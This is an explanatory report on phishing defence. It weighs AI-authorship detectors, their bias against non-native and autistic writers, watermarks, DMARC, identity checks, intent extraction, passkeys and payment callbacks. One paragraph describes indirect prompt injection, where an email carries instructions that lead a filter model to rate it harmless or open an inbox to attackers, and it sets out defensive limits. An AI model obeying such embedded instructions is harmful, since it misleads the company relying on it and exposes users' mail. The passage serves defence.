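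Another problem with teaching staff to recognise chatbot prose is that, as Chen and colleagues point out, a person who can tell that AI wrote a message hasn't necessarily recognised that it is deceptive. They also found that user studies often measure such judgements without establishing whether people avoid doing what the attacker wants. A good score on an "AI or human?" quiz is therefore little evidence that an employee will avoid a fraudulent login page.

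### Second-language writers

Verizon suggests that AI can help less experienced attackers write better English. It does the same for an honest supplier who writes in a second language. A rule against machine writing could flag the emails that supplier writes with AI, and also the ones they write alone if the detector mistakes them for machine writing.

Early tests found severe bias against non-native speakers. In the 2023 Stanford test, the seven detectors rarely misclassified texts by native speakers, but one flagged nearly 98% of the essays by non-native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The Stanford team also found that the detectors flagged fewer of the non-native essays as machine-written after ChatGPT had polished the word choice.

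Such comparisons can mislead if the two groups also write about different subjects. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing versions of the same document. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, taken from a professional editing service, and on the versions corrected by the service's native-speaking editors. The table shows results for five of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last few weeks.

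| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

After a human editor corrected a text, MAGE scored it as more human and Fast-DetectGPT scored it as more machine-like. An honest writer's result would therefore depend far more on which detector a company chose than on anything the writer did. Binoculars' near-zero false positive rate is encouraging, but a detector that flagged nothing would also achieve it, and testing on human-written manuscripts can't show how much machine writing a detector catches.

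The study includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so it measures sensitivity to style rather than bias against a group. One of its three authors works for the editing service, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text. The median manuscript had 950 words, making it far longer than most emails.

The bias seems to be worst in short texts. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, responded to the early findings by reporting that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts below its 300-word minimum. That may reassure a university that marks long essays, but many work emails are shorter than 300 words.

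Autistic people, like second-language writers, may be at risk of having their writing mistaken for AI output. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic. To test whether detectors make the same mistake, they ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut the posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, at four or five posts per thousand. Because the detector is old and the researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, the result doesn't measure bias in current detectors, but it is a reason to test them.

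### Honest senders whom a perfect detector would flag

Better detectors would reduce false accusations, but they would flag more of the mail from people who use writing aids. Some groups use these aids more than others. Liang and colleagues found that among small firms, those started after 2015 had a model write 10–15% of the text in some types of job advertisement, while those from before 1980 mostly stayed below 5%. In consumer complaints, the model-written share was 19.9% in areas with fewer university graduates and 17.4% in areas with more.

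If email follows the same pattern, a company that delayed machine-written messages would delay mail from new small suppliers two or three times as often as mail from long-established ones. It would also delay complaints from customers in less educated areas slightly more often than those from customers in more educated areas. The detector would have correctly identified these messages as machine-written, but the senders would have done nothing wrong.

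### One feature among many

Machine authorship is easier to justify as a small adjustment to a score that already includes other evidence. With *s* at 50% and *t* at 20%, it multiplies the odds that an email is malicious by 2.5. This barely matters for an ordinary email, whose probability of being malicious rises from 1% to 2.5%. But if other evidence already puts the probability at 30%, the adjustment raises it to 52%, which could be enough to send the email to an analyst.

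This holds only if the other evidence is independent of authorship. If the filter has already raised the score because the prose is unusually polished, adding points for machine authorship counts the same fact twice. The company would also need to update the adjustment as honest senders' habits change. If *t* rose to 50%, machine authorship would carry no information, and a filter that still used the old multiplier would misjudge much legitimate mail.

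### Traces in code and templates

A model can leave traces outside the visible text. The best-documented example is a phishing campaign from August 2025, whose code Microsoft's analysis tool classified as machine-written. According to Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025), the attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a file-sharing notice. The attachment's name suggested a PDF, but it was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts. Its code drew an invisible business chart and disguised the malicious instructions as a long series of words such as "revenue" and "shares".

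The tool, Security Copilot, gave five reasons for attributing the code to a model:

- long descriptive names with random characters at the end
- an over-engineered structure
- generic comments in formal business language
- a thorough but formulaic way of hiding the instructions
- technically correct elements that the file didn't need

These traces would be weak evidence of malice in ordinary software, since honest programmers use models too. They are stronger evidence in an email attachment, because few legitimate senders attach an image with a disguised script, but the disguise is suspicious whether a person or a model wrote the script. The attribution is also an AI tool's judgement of style, so it could be wrong in the same ways as an authorship detector's.

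Microsoft says such traces can become new signals for detection, but it didn't need them here. Its filter blocked the campaign because of features such as the misleading file name, a sender address identical to the visible recipient's, and a redirect to a domain already linked to phishing. The company says the attackers' use of AI affected none of these signals.

Templates can leave cruder traces, such as an unfilled placeholder where the recipient's name should be. A filter can easily search for these, but they show only that the sender was careless with a template or a chatbot. An honest recruiter in a hurry can make the same mistake.

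### A sudden change in a known sender's style

A filter can check whether an email resembles what its sender usually writes, which is a narrower test than whether a model wrote it. If a supplier's bookkeeper has sent terse, lower-case notes for three years and then sends four formal paragraphs about new bank details, the change is informative whether or not a model wrote them.

*Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) describes a way to automate this check using a separate classifier for each sender. To test it, the researchers combined 369 emails from other senders, 279 examples of business email compromise, and stylistic variants of 369 genuine emails, written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 versions were on average longer and more formal than the originals, which makes them fairly easy to tell apart. An attacker who has taken over a mailbox can read its owner's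 old messages and imitate them, which is much harder for the classifier to detect.

The other difficulty is that people also change their writing style for innocent reasons. Suppose a company has 1,000 regular correspondents. In one month, 20 of them start using a chatbot for their email, and an attacker takes over another correspondent's account and writes in a noticeably different style. A perfect detector of changed style would flag 21 accounts. An attacker controls one of them, or about 5%. That is still too low to justify blocking, but it is nearly 50 times the starting rate of one in 1,000, and high enough to justify a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. In the earlier example, machine authorship alone raised the probability only 2.5-fold.

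### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. For instance, a developer can make the model slightly favour certain words, so that a program with the right key can recognise the text later. Chambers and Kelley write that watermarking could be much more accurate than current detectors, but that OpenAI had not publicly released any new detection tool. They report that the company said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

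Short emails also make watermarks hard to detect, because a watermark is a statistical pattern that needs enough words to show up. Rewording can weaken the pattern, and an attacker who runs a model on their own machine can choose one that doesn't add a watermark. Even a watermark that always survived would flag the same 198,000 legitimate emails as the perfect authorship detector.

A watermark might even become a sign that an email is legitimate. If attackers avoided watermarked models and honest senders did not, perhaps 5% of malicious mail and 20% of legitimate mail would carry a watermark. Only 0.25% of watermarked emails would then be malicious, a quarter of the base rate. But a filter that trusted watermarks would give attackers a reason to use watermarked models again.

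Watermarks could be more useful for measurement. If the major developers adopted them, a mail provider could count watermarked emails in malicious and legitimate mail. Those counts would give minimum values for *s* and *t* without relying on writing style.

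## Signals beyond wording and how to combine them

The fact that a model wrote an email is weak evidence of fraud. The sending account and what the recipient has to do, for example, are better evidence, because an attacker can't change them by rewriting the text. On 1 June 2026, one attacker emailed more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes which checks the emails passed and what traces they left.

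Some of the emails used the name of the company's chief executive or president and asked staff to pay that person's salary into a different bank account. They contained no link or attachment. The attacker generated them with a script. Microsoft doesn't attribute the wording to a language model, but a filter would face the same problem if a model had written them.

### Sender authentication

Mail servers check senders with three standards. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the email came from one of them. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a key published by the domain's owner. An email can pass either check for a domain the recipient never sees. DMARC therefore requires at least one check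 to succeed for the domain in the visible sender address. Through DMARC, the owner can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

An email that forges the manufacturer's own address will therefore fail DMARC, however well it is written. But DMARC doesn't check whether the domain's owner is honest or whether the name displayed beside the address is real. The June attacker used Amazon's bulk-mail service and a Slovak domain set up for DKIM, so the emails passed.

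Most phishing emails seem not to forge the sender's address. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) found forged addresses in only about 10% of the emails in the Phishing Pot collection. Forgery may be rare partly because it so often fails, so the low rate doesn't show that authentication is useless.

Attackers can also get a trusted company to send the lure for them, for example by issuing a fraudulent invoice through a real invoicing service. KnowBe4 (2025) reports that abuse of platforms such as QuickBooks, Zoom and PayPal rose by 67% during 2025, and that all of these attacks passed DMARC. A DMARC pass is expected in these cases, because the platform did send the email.

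### Checking the claimed identity

Liu and colleagues' program, PiMRef, checks whether the sender's domain belongs to the organisation the email claims to come from. A compact transformer marks the phrases that claim an identity and those that ask the recipient to act. PiMRef then looks up the claimed identity in a database of 3,650 identities and their email domains. It raises an alarm if the domain doesn't match and the email asks for action. For an email that claims to come from a colleague, PiMRef compares the sender's domain with the recipient's.

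The table compares PiMRef with three other detectors on old legitimate mail, on Phishing Pot, and on 14,672 spear-phishing emails that Liu and colleagues generated with a language model.

| Detector | Legitimate mail flagged | Recall on Phishing Pot | Recall on generated emails | Seconds per email |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 93% | 86% | 0.04 |
| ChatSpamDetector (asks GPT-4) | 9.9% | 100% | 76% | 5.66 |
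| HelpHed (learned features) | 14.6% | 86% | 96% | 0.03 |
| SpamAssassin (rules) | 0.8% | 8% | 0.1% | 1.32 |

PiMRef has the best balance here. The paper's abstract gives PiMRef's false positive rate as 0.81%, but in the results that is SpamAssassin's rate. SpamAssassin's near-zero recall on the generated emails is weak evidence of how real filters perform, because those emails never passed through an attacker's server and contained no live links.

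PiMRef works only if the email claims an identity that the program can look up. Another test drew on the 8,308 phishing emails that Pajola and colleagues had generated, but the published recall of 84% covers only the 2,529 that imitated real organisations. If PiMRef caught none of the rest, its recall on the whole set would be 25%. It also raises false alarms when one organisation writes on behalf of another, as when the Wall Street Journal's newsletters come from a Dow Jones address.

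Detectors can learn misleading shortcuts from technical data too. D-Fence, another program in the comparison, flagged 97% of the legitimate emails. It relied heavily on how many servers had relayed each email, which varies widely in legitimate mail.

### The history between sender and recipient

A filter can record who writes to whom and from which address. In June, a company's filter could have detected that an unfamiliar address was using the chief executive's name and directing replies to yet another domain, no matter how well the message was written.

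A first email from an unknown sender is weak evidence of phishing on its own, because every new customer also sends one. Sender history is even less reliable when an attacker hijacks a supplier's real account, because the attacker's emails come from the supplier's address, pass its authentication checks and can continue a conversation that began years ago. Kalfar (2026), in *62% of Breaches Involved the Human Element*, reports that employees engaged with 44.2% of the emails they read from attackers posing as suppliers. Kalfar doesn't define "engaged", and the figure excludes unopened emails, but it suggests that familiar business relationships are persuasive.

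One organisation may also see too little of a campaign to recognise it. The June attacker reached an average of 1.6 people per organisation, so few of the organisations could have noticed a burst of similar emails, but a provider that handles mail for thousands of them could.

### Links and landing pages

In early 2026, 78% of the phishing emails that Microsoft detected still used a link, according to SC Media's *Microsoft: QR code, CAPTCHA-gated phishing more than double in Q1 2026* (2026). A filter can check how recently the linked domain was registered, follow any redirects, and open the page in an isolated browser to see whether it imitates another company's login screen.

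Attackers need working servers to host these pages, however fluent their text is. After the operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools, the service's traffic fell from a monthly average of 15.1 million emails in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. Microsoft saw no single replacement of comparable size. The effect on phishing overall was much smaller, with total detections falling only about 8% from the first quarter to the second.

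Attackers can hide a malicious page from filters by putting the link in a QR code inside an attached document, or by making visitors prove they are human before the page loads, which stops many automated scanners. In another campaign in June, the link led to Microsoft's own sign-in service, which then redirected the recipient to a malicious file, so a scanner that checked only the visible address found a genuine Microsoft link.

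*The New Hotness in Phishing* (Taiwo and Dubree, 2026) describes device code phishing, in which the victim gives the attacker access by completing a real sign-in on a real Microsoft page. Checking the page's address would not reveal the attack.

### The request itself

An attacker must eventually ask for something. Intent extraction uses a program, often a language model, to identify what an email asks for, on whose behalf, and what would change if the recipient agreed. The payroll email asks on the chief executive's behalf for a change of bank account, which would redirect a salary. The filter can compare this information with company rules, such as one requiring employees to change their bank details through the personnel system.

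Models differ in how well they identify the action an email requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so reliably in Toth and colleagues' small test, but *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) found mixed results across several models.

A larger problem is that the first email often makes no specific request. In Microsoft's data, 87–92% of opening emails in business email compromise were generic, such as those asking whether the recipient was at their desk. Only 3–8% asked for a specific transaction or document. A filter therefore has to reassess the conversation with each new message, and it cannot monitor the conversation if the attacker moves to the phone.

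Language models are also slow compared with simpler programs. Liu and colleagues measured 5.66 seconds per email for the GPT-4 detector, so it would take about 66 days to process a million emails one after another. PiMRef would need roughly half a day. GPT-4 is an old model, but the difference in speed remains. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of business email compromise, notes that transformers need specialised processors for speed, while models based on chosen features can take less than a millisecond on ordinary processors. A company can run fast checks on every email and send only the uncertain ones to a large model. If those made up 2% of a million emails, the GPT-4 detector would need about 31 hours, so two copies in parallel could handle them in a day.

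An email may also contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that attackers can use it against AI assistants to access the contents of an inbox. A model used in a filter could follow these instructions and rate the email harmless. The company can limit the damage by giving the model no access to other systems and accepting only answers in a fixed format. It can also let the model's answer raise an email's risk score but never cancel evidence from other checks.

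### Does AI weaken behavioural signals too?

In October 2026, the email security company Proofpoint argued that behaviour is becoming a weaker signal because attackers can use AI to make every message look normal. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), the company wants filters to assess a message's purpose instead of whether it looks unusual. In its main example, one attacker contacted more than 30 estate agents at the same firm, using a different account and asking about a different property each time. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting.

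The example supports only part of the claim. The filter had no history with these senders, but estate agents hear from strangers all day, so first contact was never much of a warning. The article also doesn't show that a model wrote the enquiries, only that a model could have done so quickly. Some odd behaviour remained, such as an enquiry that arrived at 2:58 a.m. and was followed by a meeting invitation 13 minutes later. A filter that looked across the whole firm could also have detected that dozens of new contacts wanted the same thing.

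Kalfar had argued in June that the most reliable signals are often behavioural anomalies, including "unexpected requests" and "abnormal payment workflows". Proofpoint would presumably classify an unexpected request as intent, so part of this disagreement is about labels. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Kalfar was writing for Abnormal, which sells behavioural detection, and Proofpoint advertises "intent-based protection" and, on the same page, its "intent and behavior signals". A fair test would run both approaches on the same mail and report recall and false alarms for each.

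In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson calls the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Larson describes a group called TA4903 whose lures got worse after it adopted AI tools. The text often didn't match the subject line or attachment, some emails had no text, and the group's AI-coded phishing sites looked alike. More careful attackers may be missing from Proofpoint's data, but the case shows that attackers who could use AI to appear normal don't always manage it.

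Proofpoint's claim is most defensible when limited to behavioural signals that come from text, such as a sender's usual style or a reused template. AI weakens these much more than it weakens signals from accounts and past contact.

### One message, four signals

Suppose the manufacturer's payroll clerk gets an email in the sales director's name, asking to have next month's salary paid into a new account. The email is polite and well written, with no deadline, link or attachment. It passes DMARC, but the company has never received email from that address.

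The table starts from a 1% chance that an incoming email is malicious. Each signal multiplies the odds by a factor equal to its frequency in malicious mail divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. The factors are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Factor | Chance that the email is malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any check | | 1% |
| Harmless wording | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Passes DMARC | 1 | 0.5% |
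| Employee's name on an unknown address | 20 | 9% |
| Request to change bank details | 30 | 75% |

A filter that used all four signals would hold this email for review, while one that checked only the wording would pass it. Logistic regression does the same calculation by adding the logarithms of the factors, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

If the real sales director had written from the usual work address, the factor for sender history might be 0.1 instead of 20. The final probability would then be 1.5%, and the filter would correctly deliver the email. But an email from an attacker who had hijacked the director's account would also score 1.5%. With only these four signals, no choice of factors could separate the two cases, so the company needs a check outside the email.

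### Signals that overlap

Multiplying factors is valid only if the signals are independent within malicious mail and within legitimate mail, and many aren't. For example, an address that is new to the company usually has a domain that is also new to the company.

Suppose each of these signals appears in 80% of malicious emails and 5% of legitimate ones, so that seeing one multiplies the odds that an email is malicious by 16. If the signals were independent, seeing both would multiply the odds by 256, raising a 1% chance to 72%. But if both appear together in 76% of malicious emails and 4.5% of legitimate ones, the correct factor is 76 / 4.5, or about 17, and the chance rises to only 15%. The second signal adds almost nothing because it mostly repeats the first. A filter that treated the signals as independent would hold many emails from new customers.

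Two signals can also be stronger together than they look if they rarely occur together in legitimate email. Employees who change banks normally write from their work accounts. If 5% of legitimate emails come from new addresses and 0.1% ask for a change of bank details, one in 20,000 would do both if the two were independent. If the real figure is one in 100,000, the combined factor is five times the product of the separate factors. In the payroll example, that would raise the 75% to 94%.

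A company can avoid both mistakes by training the combined score on its own labelled mail, using a method that can learn how signals interact. If it has too few examples, it can group related signals and count only the strongest in each group. Likewise, if a company buys a second filter that consults the same list of bad domains as the first, the two filters provide only one piece of evidence.

### Attacks that leave email

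Even a perfect mail filter would miss attacks outside email. In Verizon's 2026 DBIR, 41% of social engineering breaches involved vectors "other than just Email". Some of these breaches also involved an email, so a mail filter might have stopped them.

Some attackers use email only to start a conversation. In Verizon's gateway data, 5% of blocked attacks asked for a phone call and 3% resembled business email compromise. KnowBe4 similarly found that a phone number was the only payload in 5.5% of phishing emails.

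Chat and phone attacks are growing on Microsoft Teams, whose traffic typically bypasses email gateways. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft was recording nearly ten times as many malicious Teams calls per week as in mid-2025, though a growing share went unanswered or ended quickly. Text messages are another gap in detection, because companies mostly can't see phishing attempts sent to employees' own phones. Verizon found that large organisations detected a median of 48 text-message phishing attempts a year on the phones they managed. In simulations, phone and text lures had a somewhat higher success rate than emailed ones.

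Some checks also work in these channels. A chat program can warn an employee when someone claiming to be from the help desk is writing from an outside account, much as PiMRef compares an email's claimed sender with its domain.

### Sign-in that a fake page can't copy

Other controls are designed on the assumption that someone will eventually believe a lure. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website holds one, and the other stays with the employee, on a device or in a password manager. The employee's device uses this key only for the web domain where the employee created the passkey. Even if the payroll clerk believed the fake login page was real, there would be no password to enter, and the passkey would not work there.

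One-time codes protect less well, because a fake page can relay the password and code to the real site while the victim is typing. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes an April 2026 campaign that got past such codes this way. In a year-long Google study published in 2019, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. No user who signed in only with a security key, which works on the same principle as a passkey, fell for targeted phishing. People who choose security keys may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

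The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that promotes passkeys, reports that 57% of organisations still rely on phishable methods for employees' daily sign-in. If a company adds passkeys but still accepts passwords, an attacker can steer the victim towards using the password. Authsignal's *The UK's NCSC made the strongest official case for passkeys* quotes a British government warning that such "downgrade attacks" will become more common.

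Passkeys also don't stop device code phishing, because the victim signs in on the genuine site, where the passkey works as intended. A company that doesn't need device code sign-in can switch it off.

### Payment and help-desk checks

No form of sign-in can stop a clerk from acting on a fraudulent request to redirect a salary. The simplest protection is to confirm every change of bank details through a second channel, such as a call to a number already on file. A number given in the email is no good, because the attacker may answer it. The check works equally well whether the request comes from a stranger or a hijacked account, and however well the email is written.

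Verifying a requested change by phone is also cheap. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or $123,000 per complaint on average. If one request in 1,000 were fraudulent and caused an average loss, each unverified change would carry an expected loss of $123, far more than a short phone call costs. A few very large losses probably raise the average, but the call would still be worthwhile if the typical loss were a tenth as large.

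Help desks need a similar rule, because an attacker who persuades them to reset a password or register a new phone can get around even the strongest sign-in method. Staff can call the employee back on a known number or ask a manager to confirm the request. A familiar voice isn't enough, since KnowBe4 says 77% of the callback numbers in phishing emails used AI-generated voices. Verizon says that because help-desk staff are there to be helpful, training them for this is harder than teaching people to inspect an email.

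### Quick reporting

A clerk who realises the mistake within minutes can still prevent much of the harm. The company can reset the password and remove the same email from other mailboxes. Microsoft's mail service can remove delivered emails automatically once it recognises them as malicious. The company should also end every open session. IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator, warns in an advisory that device code attackers can keep their access through sign-in tokens, which work without a password.

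Fast reporting also matters for recovering money. The FBI's complaint centre can ask banks to freeze a fraudulent transfer before the criminals move it on. In 2023, it did this for 3,008 complaints involving $758 million, and the banks froze $538 million, or 71%. Because the centre does this only when the money might still be recovered, victims who report late can expect to get back much less.
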